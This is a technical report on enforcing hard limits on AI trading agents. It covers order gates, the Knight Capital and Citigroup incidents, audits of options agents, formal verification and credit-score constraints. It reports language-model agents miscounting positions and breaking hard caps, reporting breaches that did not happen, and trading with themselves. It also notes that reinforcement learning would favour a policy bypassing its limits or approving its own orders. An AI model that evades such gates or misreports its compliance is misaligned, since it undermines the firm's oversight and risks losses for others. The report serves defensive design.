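A policy can get around a cap on single orders by splitting a large order into smaller ones, so the gate also has to limit their total. With only a $5 million limit on each order, an $8 million purchase would pass as forty orders of $200,000. If the total were also limited to $5 million, the gate would accept the first 25 orders and reject the 26th.

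The total can cover one parent order, as ESMA expects for sliced orders, or all of an account's trading in one share over a day. A daily total also includes pieces that a policy sends as separate orders with no common parent.

Checks on totals can still fail when several agents share a limit. Suppose two agents trade for the same desk, which has $3 million of room left. Each agent looks up the remaining room and sends an order for $2.5 million. Either order would fit alone, but together they take the desk $2 million over its limit.

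| Event | Room without reservation | Room with reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $3m | $3m |
| Agent A sends $2.5m | $3m, order passes | $0.5m, order passes |
| Agent B sends $2.5m | $3m, order passes | $0.5m, gate rejects the order |
| Accepted orders fill | $2m over the limit | $0.5m left |

The gate must test an order and reserve room for it in one step that no other order can interrupt. If it tests both orders before reserving room for either, both will pass. Handling orders one at a time solves this but adds a short delay. A firm that can't accept the delay can divide the room in advance, giving each agent $1.5 million. Neither agent could then send a $2.5 million order, even if the other wasn't using its share.

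Reservations also tie up room for orders that may never fill. If agent A places a buy order far below the market price, that order could block agent B all day. The firm can limit this by giving orders an expiry time or capping the share of the room that open orders may reserve.

### Keeping the gate out of the model's reach

A limit is hard only if the policy can't bypass or disable it. The gate, not the policy, should therefore hold the passwords or keys for the broker's systems, so that the policy can reach the market only through the gate. The policy also shouldn't be able to change the limits or approve its own orders, since reinforcement learning would favour those actions if they raised profit.

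The gate should get its positions from the broker's or exchange's reports of completed trades, because the policy's own figures may be wrong. A rule written into a language model's prompt meets none of these conditions, since it works only when the model follows it. Keeping the check outside the model matters even more if someone may be trying to mislead the agent, because the misleading text could also override a rule in the prompt.

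Such a gate can be a short program with fixed rules, so it is easier to prove correct than a neural network.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because its order router had no working count of what it had already traded. The failure involved ordinary software, not a learned model. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

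The router received parent orders and sent child orders to trading venues. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares executed for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the count to another part of the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician didn't install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

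On 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and activated the old function, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with long positions of $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of $3.15 billion in 74 others.

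The average execution was for about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would probably have stopped few of the orders. Comparing the shares leaving the router with the shares ordered would have caught the fault, but the SEC found that Knight had no such control. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't send that information to the router. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when its activity became abnormal. Knight did cap order prices, but the cap didn't apply to these orders because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

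Knight's limits on total exposure didn't stop the orders either. Some trading groups had position limits, but these ignored open orders, and the firm as a whole had no capital threshold to stop orders automatically. The unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit on its gross position, which adds purchases and short sales together, but that limit wasn't connected to order entry. Knight's gross position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, eventually reaching $6.65 billion. At that pace, an automatic stop at the account's limit would have triggered within a second.

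Knight instead relied on people to notice problems. Senior staff saw the account growing, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when volume was high. Before the market opened, 97 automated emails mentioned an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the market access rule.

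### Citigroup's basket, May 2022

Citigroup had many more controls than Knight, and they stopped most of a mistaken order. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed that figure into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened next.

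| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order management system | $248 billion |
| Passed on to the algorithmic trading system | $196 billion |
| Blocked on arrival there | $7 billion |
| Sent to the execution algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended while the algorithm was trading | $163 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

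The controls and the trader's cancellation kept the sale to 0.3% of what the trader had entered, but that was 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million. The damage might have been much worse if the execution algorithm hadn't been designed to spread its sales over the day.

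The main missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. The London desk had a hard block on any single item above $2 billion, but the items in this basket averaged about $1.3 billion. A basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without triggering the block.

The soft blocks failed because the trader could override them all at once. A single pop-up listed 711 warnings, some hard and some soft, and showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode all the soft ones. A second pop-up showed that the remaining basket was worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A firm that relies on a person to approve an agent's orders could face the same problem, especially if that person sees hundreds of routine requests a day.

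Controls inside the trading system suspended 242 orders while the algorithm was running. Citigroup had loosened one of the main controls when markets became volatile early in the COVID-19 pandemic and hadn't since reviewed whether the new level was effective.

Human monitoring was slow here too. The team that watched internal orders had handed its monitoring to another desk because of staff leave, eight minutes before the trader entered the basket. That desk didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts the basket produced. A separate team's software filtered out all but eight of them, and the team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the remaining orders.

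The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another £33.9 million, partly for breaking its rule on algorithmic trading. The PRA's fine covered failings from April 2018 to May 2022, according to The TRADE's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*, so the weaknesses existed long before the mistake.

### Which options-trading agents have a gate

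Language-model agents now place orders through retail brokers, often with fewer controls than Citigroup had. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), an October 2026 audit, examined agents that trade options. Wang and Saxena searched GitHub, brokers' documentation and the research literature, and chose 26 systems to score: all eight broker interfaces they found, two academic systems, all seven open-source projects with at least 20 GitHub stars, and nine less popular projects picked to cover a range of designs. Of the 26 systems, 22 could place orders.

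Options show why a cap on order size may not limit losses. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price until a set date, and its seller must buy the shares if the buyer uses that right. Suppose an agent sells a put at $100 and buys another at $95, and collects a net $1 a share. If the share price falls to zero, the agent buys at $100 and sells at $95, so its loss is

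(100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400.

If the agent leaves out the second put and still collects $1 a share, its worst loss is

(100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900.

A cap of ten contracts applies equally to covered and uncovered calls. A call gives its buyer the right to buy shares. If an agent sells one without owning the shares or another call that covers it, the potential loss is unlimited because the share price has no ceiling. A gate for options therefore has to calculate the maximum loss from all the parts of a position together. It must also allow for one part filling without the other. One system, alpaca-options-agent, avoids partial fills of this kind by sending both parts as a single order.

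The systems that could place orders divide as follows.

| | Has a limit the agent can't clear | Has no such limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computes and enforces maximum loss | Agentic-Trader, alpaca-options-agent | Alpaca, Robinhood |
| Does not | tastytrade, Interactive Brokers, TradeStation, five open-source projects | Ten systems, including OKX, Public and Webull |

Ten of the 22 had a limit that the agent could not clear, but this overstates how common such limits are. Six of the ten were among the less popular projects. Of the eight broker interfaces and seven popular open-source projects, only four had one. The definition also includes a requirement that a person approve every order, which is how Interactive Brokers and TradeStation qualify, but a person may approve a put sale without noticing that the protective put is missing. Wang and Saxena also count tastytrade, although they describe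 its only order-level gate as a confirmation code that the agent can request and use itself.

Other systems had controls that did little. Webull's code contained limits on order value and quantity, but the routines that checked option orders never used them. Tasty-agent relied only on an instruction to the model to require confirmation. OpenProphet stored its limits where the agent could overwrite them. Altogether, 13 of the 26 systems could incur an unlimited loss.

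The scores are based on code and documents published at one point in time, so they may miss controls that a broker doesn't disclose. One person did the original scoring, with help from a language model for half the systems, and Wang and Saxena did not measure whether a second person would agree. They found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent.

### Agents that misread their own positions

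Some agents break limits that they are trying to follow. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models simulated accounts of $10,000 each and had them trade at live prices from 13 April to 13 May 2026. The agents could trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 American stocks, and made decisions every four hours. In one version, the prompt contained hard rules and softer preferences, including a cap of 15% of the account in any one asset. The agent had to list the rules it had checked before trading, and a separate program scored its compliance.

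| Model | Decision rounds that met every hard rule | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 88.8% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.7% | 5.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 83.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61.3% | 4.4% |

The agents broke the cap on single assets most often. GPT-5.4 broke it 31 times per 100 decisions and Qwen3-Max 36 times. Zhao and colleagues read the agents' recorded reasoning and found that these two usually took the cap into account but failed to correctly add up the existing position, the new order and the effect of price changes.

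On 5 May, GPT-5.4 had 13.66% of its account in the cryptocurrency SOL. It bought another $600 worth after concluding that the holding would stay below 15%, but the purchase raised it to 19.44%. Two hours later, it ordered another $900 worth, which raised the holding to 28.04%. A gate using the first test in this section would have allowed a purchase of only about $140 and rejected both orders.

Qwen3-Max used the cap as a target. On the first day it put $1,500, exactly 15% of the account, into the cryptocurrency ETH, and a price rise took the holding to 15.69%. The agent correctly identified the cause but trimmed the holding back to exactly 15%, so any further rise would break the cap again. In the same round it requested a SOL position of 15%, then another SOL order of the same size, apparently without accounting for the first. The compliance program counted the two together as 27.74% of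 the account, although the trading record shows no order or trade matching the second request.

Agents can also report breaches that don't exist. On 19 April, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that two of its holdings were over the cap and sold some of each, but neither was over the cap. An agent's list of the rules it checked therefore can't replace looking up the position.

A firm can't detect these failures from returns. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return, but GPT-5.4 broke a hard rule in about a third of its decision rounds and DeepSeek-V3.2 in about an eighth. The test lasted a month, and newer models may do the arithmetic better. But the arithmetic is simple for the gate to do, so a firm has little reason to depend on the model for it.

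### What a gate costs an agent doing ordinary work

A gate can also hinder legitimate trading. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured this in a simulated market with two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The models either bought 40 lots of a share as cheaply as possible or made a market, which means offering to buy and sell at the same time to earn the difference in price. There were 1,440 sessions with Haiku and 240 with Sonnet, each lasting 12 simulated minutes with a decision every minute.

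The basic gate rejected orders larger than twice the quantity normally available at the best prices, orders that would add a third price level to the agent's offers on one side, and orders that would trade against the agent's own offer. A stricter version also capped the agent's total open orders on each side. Separate surveillance rules checked the completed sessions for suspicious patterns.

The buying task produced no alerts. In market making, every alert was for a *self-match*, where the agent traded with itself. Self-matches can mislead other traders because they add to the reported volume without changing who owns the shares. With no gate and no reminder about conduct, Sonnet matched with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. Adding a one-sentence reminder to the prompt cut this to 2 of 30. Without a gate, Haiku matched with itself in 3 of 240 sessions.

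Both gates reduced the alerts to zero because they reject any order that would match one of the agent's own. With a gate in place, the alert count no longer shows how the agent behaves, so a firm has to check the rejections in the gate's log.

The stricter gate rejected 89 of Sonnet's orders. Nandi and colleagues attribute 63 rejections to the rule on price levels, 16 to self-matches and 9 to the cap on total open orders, which leaves one unexplained. Sonnet's completed two-sided trading fell by about 15%. The rule on price levels seems to have caused most of that drop, so a firm could relax that rule and keep the running total. The stricter gate also lowered the share of the buying task that Haiku completed, by about five percentage points from roughly 60%.

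The reminder had less predictable effects. It reduced Sonnet's self-matches without detectably reducing its trading. Haiku traded less with the reminder, and its conduct did not detectably improve because it had rarely matched with itself before.

The experiment also shows why the gate needs a rule for malformed orders. In 98 of the Haiku sessions and 20 of the Sonnet sessions, at least one reply was not in the required format. The simulator treated such a reply as a decision to do nothing. These costs come from a simple simulated market, so a firm would need to measure its own.

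### Kill switches

A *kill switch* blocks new orders and cancels open ones, for one strategy, one desk or the whole firm. RTS 6 requires trading firms in the EU to have one. Kill switches are separate from the circuit breakers that halt trading across a market.

A kill switch doesn't undo completed trades. Citigroup's trader cancelled the rest of the basket, but that did not reverse the $1.4 billion of share sales already made. Knight still had $6.65 billion of unwanted positions when its router stopped, and it lost about 7% of that amount. Stopping sooner would have left less to unwind, which is a good reason for automatic triggers. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, based on their profits and losses, but it did not cover the router.

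Wang and Saxena found that only 5 of the 22 options systems that could place orders enforced a kill switch together with logging and alerts. Robinhood's was the only broker interface that did.

Stopping can cause a loss if it interrupts a trade that has several parts. Suppose a fund buys $10 million of shares in one oil company and plans to sell short $10 million of shares in another, so that the effects of oil price changes largely cancel out. If the switch triggers between the two trades, a 3% fall in oil shares costs the fund $300,000, whereas the loss would have been close to zero with both trades in place. Similarly, an options agent that has sold one put and is waiting to buy the other could lose up to $9,900 instead of $400. A switch that cancels every open order also cancels any standing instructions to sell if the price falls.

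The rules in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues included a stop of this kind. If an account lost more than 5% in a day, the system was to cancel its open orders and suspend the agent's trading for the rest of the session. Suppose an account starts the day at $10,000 and still holds $8,000 in cryptocurrencies when trading is suspended. If their prices then fall 10%, the account loses another $800, and the agent can't sell to prevent it.

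One alternative is a reduce-only mode, in which the gate allows only orders that shrink a position or complete a hedge. For hedges, the gate needs a record of which positions belong together. The mode works only if the position records are right, and they may be wrong in the emergency that triggered the switch. Knight's monitoring tool, for example, was inaccurate on the morning of its trading failure.

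The switch could instead sell everything automatically. This removes the exposure, but a large forced sale may get poor prices and push the market down further. If a position is too large to sell quickly, a firm may do better to stop the policy and have a trader reduce the holding by hand. That trader needs a route to the market that has its own limits and that the kill switch doesn't block.

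## Proving that a limit holds

Testing shows that a system kept its limits in the cases someone tried, while a proof covers every case in a stated range, even if there are infinitely many. A firm with a learned trading or lending system can try to prove properties of the network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of fitted numbers, or of the ordinary code around it, such as the gate that checks each order.

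### Bounding a network's output

Suppose a tiny network sets the size of the next slice of a large sale. Its inputs are x₁, the fraction of the shares still unsold, and x₂, the fraction of the time left. The order size, in thousands of shares, is

y = 2·relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂),

where relu(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the firm wants to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

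*Interval bounds* carry the input ranges through the network one step at a time. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first relu lies between 0 and 1 and contributes at most 2. The second contributes at most 1. This gives an upper bound of 3 on y, which doesn't settle whether y can exceed 2.5. The bound is loose because the two terms can't both reach their maximums, which occur at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 respectively.

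*Case splitting* divides the input range and bounds each part separately.

| Range of x₂ | Most from first term | Most from second term | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows cover every input and neither bound exceeds 2.5, which proves the limit. The true maximum is 2, reached when nothing has been sold and no time is left. But splitting alone cannot prove a limit of exactly 2, because the part from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = ε has a bound of 2 + ε, however small ε is.

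A solver can find the exact answer by splitting on the relu instead of the inputs. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2. Otherwise y = x₂, which is at most 1. Each case is a linear problem that standard software solves exactly. The solver searches both cases for an input with y above 2.5 and finds none, which proves the limit. If the limit were 1.9, it would return a counterexample such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Larger networks are harder to check because each relu that could go either way can double the number of cases. With 50 such relus, there are up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a thousand trillion.

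The best current tools reduce this work by bounding each relu with a straight line instead of a number. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Substituting this into the example gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1) + x₂ = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

The two x₂ terms cancel, so a single calculation gives the true maximum. This rarely happens in larger networks, so the tools split the problem into cases wherever the bounding lines are too loose. Combining bounding lines with case splitting is called *branch and bound*.

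The proof applies only to inputs within the stated range. If a faulty share count made x₁ equal 1.5 near the close, the network would order 3,000 shares. Code has to reject such inputs before they reach the network. The proof also applies only to one set of fitted numbers, so the firm must repeat it after every retraining.

### How hard the problem is in theory

Finding an input that breaks a limit in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every network. Proving that no counterexample exists is the same problem with the answer reversed, which makes it co-NP-complete. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) collects results for several such questions.

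| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does the output stay within a limit for all inputs in a range? | co-NP-complete |
| Do two networks always give the same output? | co-NP-complete |
| Does the output never fall when one input rises? | co-NP-complete |
| Can some choice of values for a few inputs, from a fixed list, force one decision whatever the others are? | One level harder (Σ₂-complete) |
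| Can an output break a limit if the network's own fitted numbers may vary slightly? | ∃ℝ-complete |

The first four rows are for relu networks. A lender might ask the fourth question to find out whether some combination of postcode and occupation always leads to approval. The class ∃ℝ contains problems as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Wurm proved that the last question is this hard even if the network has no relus, because it involves multiplying unknown numbers together.

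Networks that use smooth functions in place of ReLU can also be harder to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) finds that, for several of these functions, exact verification is at least as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ. It also finds that a robust variant of the problem is only NP-complete.

These results concern the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a *complete* verifier, which always reaches an answer given enough time, must use branch and bound and may take exponentially long. An incomplete verifier is faster but sometimes can't decide, so designers have to choose between the two.

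### What current verifiers handle

The best evidence on how verification tools perform in practice comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on networks that range from about a hundred parameters (fitted numbers) to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the questions in the main track (3,164 of 3,373) with either a proof or a counterexample. The table compares it with PyRAT, which came third.

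| Network | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

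A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network was among the easier ones for the winner, partly because some of the questions about it let only a single pixel vary. PyRAT settled most of those questions but few about the drone controller, which has only 275 parameters. For the traffic-sign networks, all 36 of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples, so it did not prove that any limit held.

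None of the benchmarks was a trading or credit model. An execution policy with a handful of inputs and a few thousand parameters looks most like the collision-avoidance network. Nine of the tools settled at least 95% of the questions about that network, with a limit of about two minutes per question. A portfolio policy that takes in months of prices for hundreds of shares has far more inputs, and a large language model is far outside the range of networks tested in the competition.

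Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect. Of these, α,β-CROWN gave one and another tool gave 955, which its developer attributed partly to a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. A wrong report that a limit holds is harder to catch, because only a counterexample exposes it. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, but the designers had already removed most of the questions with known counterexamples, so the competition offered little check on those results. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

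Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact. The deployed network rounds at every step, and different hardware can round differently. A firm can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than it needs. In the example, the split at 0.5 gives a bound of exactly 2.5, which leaves no margin. Splitting the lower half again at 0.25 reduces the largest bound to 2.25.

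But a firm that only wants to cap order size hardly needs a proof about the network. One line of code that caps y at 2.5 gives the same guarantee and still works after retraining. A proof is more useful for properties that compare the network's outputs on different inputs, such as monotonicity of a credit score, or a requirement that a tiny change in price never turns a large purchase into a large sale. A check on a single output can't detect a breach of either property, because that requires knowing what the network would have done with a different input.

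### Proving that a gate keeps its limit

Ordinary code is easier to reason about because people wrote it to follow rules. The gate in the previous section accepts a purchase of q only if P + B + q ≤ L, where P is the position, B the open orders to buy and L the limit. The firm wants to prove that P + B never exceeds L, however many orders arrive. It only needs to show that P + B starts within L and that no single event can then raise it above L.

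| Event | Effect on P + B |
|---|---|
| Gate accepts a purchase of q | Rises by q, but the test keeps it within L |
| Part of a purchase fills | No change, since the amount moves from B to P |
| Exchange confirms a cancellation | Falls |
| A sale fills | Falls |

This proof by induction covers sequences of any length. It works if the gate counts shares. If the gate counts dollars, a price rise increases P without any order, so the table needs another row and the claim is false. Counting shares also has an exception, because a two-for-one split doubles the position overnight. Writing out the proof requires the firm to list such events, which is useful even before a computer checks the proof.

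### Imandra's tools for financial software

The company Imandra makes a program of the same name that finds and checks proofs, known as a theorem prover. *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)* (2020) lists Goldman Sachs, the trading-software supplier Itiviti and the trading venue OneChronos among Imandra's users. Engineers write a model of their system in a programming language that is also a formal logic, so they can run the model and prove things about it. They state a property as a function that should return "true" for every input. Imandra returns either a proof or an input for which the property fails.

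Rules for ranking orders show why this is useful. Suppose a trading venue ranks buy orders by price, except that when two prices are within a penny of each other, the larger order goes first. Three orders arrive:

- A: 100 shares at £10.02
- B: 200 shares at £10.01
- C: 300 shares at £10.00

B ranks ahead of A because it is larger, and C ranks ahead of B for the same reason. But A and C are two pence apart, so A ranks ahead of C on price. The ranking is circular, so which order trades first depends on the sequence in which the software compares them. Tests on pairs of orders would never reveal this. A prover that checks whether the ranking is consistent for every three orders would return a trio like this one as a counterexample.

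*Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) describes Imandra's newer system, in which language-model agents translate existing source code into a formal model in Imandra's language and pass it to the prover. The case studies include the expiry of timed orders on the London Stock Exchange, the exchange's fees, and a program that nets payments among several parties. In a benchmark of questions about program behaviour, access to the prover raised accuracy by 41 to 47 percentage points. The size of the gain is uncertain because the developers designed the benchmark themselves and a language model graded the answers.

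A proof produced this way applies to the translated model. If the translation drops a special case, the prover can correctly prove a property that the original program lacks. The translated model can be run, so a firm can replay past orders through both versions and look for differences, but this test can miss any that those orders don't trigger.

### Verified auctions and an exchange's records

A verified program can also check the output of another program that nobody has verified. Stock exchanges often open the day with a *call auction*, which collects orders for a while and then matches them all at one price. Sarswat and Singh (2020), in *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets*, verified an algorithm for such auctions in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a human-written proof. Their version treated each order as a single share. They noted that regulators' guidelines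 usually don't specify a matching program completely, and that nobody had proved the guidelines consistent with one another.

Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024), in *Double Auctions*, extended the work to orders of any size. They proved that their program's matching is *fair*, meaning that no order trades while a better one on the same side is left partly unfilled. They also proved that no other matching at a single price trades more shares. The proofs took about 450 lemmas and theorems and 9,000 lines of Coq.

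Another of their theorems makes the program useful for checking an exchange's records. If two fair matchings have the same total volume, every order trades the same quantity in both. Suppose the bids are for 100 shares at £10.02 and 100 at £10.00, and the only seller offers 150 at £9.99. Any fair matching that trades all 150 must fill the first bid and give the second 50 shares. So if the exchange's records show a different quantity for either bid, the exchange broke the rules or recorded its orders or trades wrongly.

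Garg and colleagues ran the checker on one day's opening auctions for 100 large stocks at a real exchange, and it flagged three. In each case the exchange had left unmatched an order to sell at any price. The records showed a change to each order, made at the exact microsecond and price of the auction. Garg and colleagues suspect that the exchange's own system generated the changes under a rule they didn't know about. When they removed these orders from the data, the checker found no violations. The checker had correctly found departures from the formal specification, but the specification may have been missing one of the exchange's rules.

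During the rest of the day, exchanges match each order as it arrives. *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (2022) introduced a verified program and checker for this kind of trading. The program's specification has three parts: no two orders left waiting could trade with each other, better-priced and earlier orders trade first, and quantities add up. In *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (2024), Garg and Sarswat explain that these three properties allow only one possible output for any sequence of orders.

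The 2022 program would have needed a few days to check ten million orders. Garg and Sarswat wrote a faster version that takes less than two minutes, and they proved that it always gives the same output as the old one. This took about 1,500 more lines of Coq. They had expected a simple change, but Coq's standard library lacked important guarantees about the data structure they used, so they had to prove those themselves.

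This work concerns exchanges, but a trading firm could use the same approach for its own limits. The firm could write a slow, simple gate, prove it correct, and run it each night on the day's orders to check the decisions of the fast gate it trades with.

### The Lean-Agent Protocol

A proposal from April 2026 would require a proof for every trade. Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, calls it the Lean-Agent Protocol, after Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq. It works as follows:

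1. Compliance staff write a policy in English, such as "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital."
2. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, translates the policy into Lean. If Lean rejects the result, Aristotle repairs it and tries again.
3. A trading agent proposes an order. Software intercepts it and combines its details with current figures, such as the capital available, to form a mathematical claim that the order complies.
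4. Lean tries to verify the claim. The order goes ahead if Lean succeeds. Otherwise the software blocks it and logs the reason.

Aristotle is a strong prover that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that Lean checked. The protocol also puts the decision outside the trading agent, as any good gate does. But the paper's claims about speed and certainty go well beyond its evidence.

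Rashie gives a time of about 5 microseconds per verification. That figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for deciding which users may access which resources, and measures how long a Lean model of Cedar takes to evaluate one test request, not how long Lean takes to prove that a trade complies. The paper contains no timings for trades. It also argues that the slow work of finding proofs happens in advance, but each trade has new numbers, so the system must still establish that the trade complies while the order waits. For a simple limit, this means comparing two numbers, which ordinary code already does quickly.

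The claim of certainty depends on the translation of the policy into Lean. Rashie acknowledges that Aristotle's output is correct "relative to the formalized problem statement". The 10% policy has at least three reasonable readings, and Lean would accept any of them. The table shows how much a firm that starts the day with $10 million could spend in ten trades, each as large as the rule permits.

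| Reading of the policy | Spent after ten trades |
|---|---|
| Each trade is at most 10% of the capital at the start of the day | $10 million |
| Each trade is at most 10% of the capital still unspent | $6.5 million |
| All the day's trades together are at most 10% of the capital | $1 million |

If the compliance officer meant the third reading and Aristotle used the first, every trade would come with a valid proof, and the firm could spend ten times what the officer intended. Lean can't detect this mistake, because it lies in how the English sentence was interpreted. The paper's rollout plan starts with a trial in which staff compare Lean's results with human compliance reviews. This could show how often the translation is wrong, but the paper reports no results from such a trial.

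The protocol also treats a failed proof as a refutation. Lean may fail to verify a true claim, especially when the rules are complicated, and the software would then block a permitted order. This is usually the safe mistake, but it could harm the firm if the order would have reduced its risk.

When a loan is refused, another language model would turn the failed condition into a plain-language reason for the applicant. Rashie describes this as a one-to-one translation, but nothing proves that the model's explanation is accurate. A sentence written in advance for each rule would be safer.

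The paper says the protocol directly satisfies the American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. A proof can show that orders stay below a threshold, but the broker still has to choose an appropriate threshold and keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control. The paper also says Knight Capital's failure in 2012 helped lead to the rule, but the rule was already in force by then.

### What every proof assumes

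A proof that a firm's orders stay within a limit depends on several facts about the world outside the proof:

- **The formal statement matches the rule.** People have to check this by reading it and trying examples, including orders the rule should block.
- **Positions and prices are accurate.** If the records show a holding of $4 million and the true figure is $7 million, a gate with a $10 million limit can approve another $6 million. The theorem still holds for the recorded figures, but the real holding reaches $13 million.
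- **Every order goes through the code that the firm verified.** Webull's option orders, for instance, bypassed its size limits.
- **The code in use is the code in the proof.** At Knight, one server was still running an old version.
- **The supporting tools work.** These include the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware.

The firm can test most of these assumptions, and should focus its testing on them once the proof is done. It can reconcile positions with its broker, check the exchange for orders missing from the gate's log, and compare the software on every server with the approved version.

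### When a comparison is enough

Enforcing a cap Q on the size q of a single order takes only the comparison q ≤ Q. A developer can test it with orders just below, exactly at and just above the cap, and with negative, missing and enormous quantities. A formal proof would add very little, because the code is almost identical to the statement to be proved. The same is true of a ceiling on loan repayments as a share of income, although defining income may take careful thought.

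Proof becomes more useful when limits interact. Suppose one step caps orders at 2,500 shares and a later step rounds them up to a multiple of 1,000. Each step passes its own tests, but together they turn an order for 2,600 shares into one for 3,000. With a dozen such steps, testing every combination is impractical, but a prover can search for any order that ends up above the cap. It can also search for states in which the limits together rule out every action.

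Concurrency is an even better reason to prove that a limit holds. When two agents share a limit, as in the earlier case, the software might handle each order in three separate steps: reading the room left, testing the order and writing the new total. The steps for two orders can interleave in 20 ways. In 18 of them, the software reads the room left for each order before it writes the new total for the other, so both orders may pass when only one fits. With five agents placing one order each, there are about 168 million ways. Ordinary testing may miss the ones that break the limit because they depend on timing differences of microseconds. A proof covers them all, and it can confirm that combining the three steps into one removes the problem.

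Complex order types are the third case. Some orders follow the market price, others stay hidden until a condition is met, and a trader can change an order while part of it is filling. The gate's proof would need a new row for each kind of event. For most firms, the best place to start is the code that keeps the running totals, because every position limit depends on it and it changes much less often than the learned policy.

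## Credit scores with guaranteed properties

A cap on loan size applies to one decision at a time. Lenders also constrain how a credit score changes when an applicant's details change.

### Why lenders constrain the shape

A model can break a monotonicity rule that all of its training data satisfy. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a small decision tree that sets loan sizes. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and a contract length of 9 gets a high loan, but an applicant with the same income and a contract length of 10 gets a medium one. The tree classifies all five of its training records correctly, and in those records a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan.

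A model can also learn misleading patterns from real data. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, studied 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The default rate rose as customers fell up to three months behind on payments, then dropped at four. They suggest that collection agencies may press hardest on the oldest debts, and that the data may contain few people with very bad records because such people seldom have cards. A neural network without constraints learned the drop and treated some longer delays as safer than shorter ones.

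On the American dataset Give Me Some Credit, an unconstrained model penalised a payment 30 to 59 days late more than one 60 to 89 days late. A customer who knew this and had already missed the 30-day mark could have got a better score by waiting another month to pay.

### Monotonicity in one input and between two

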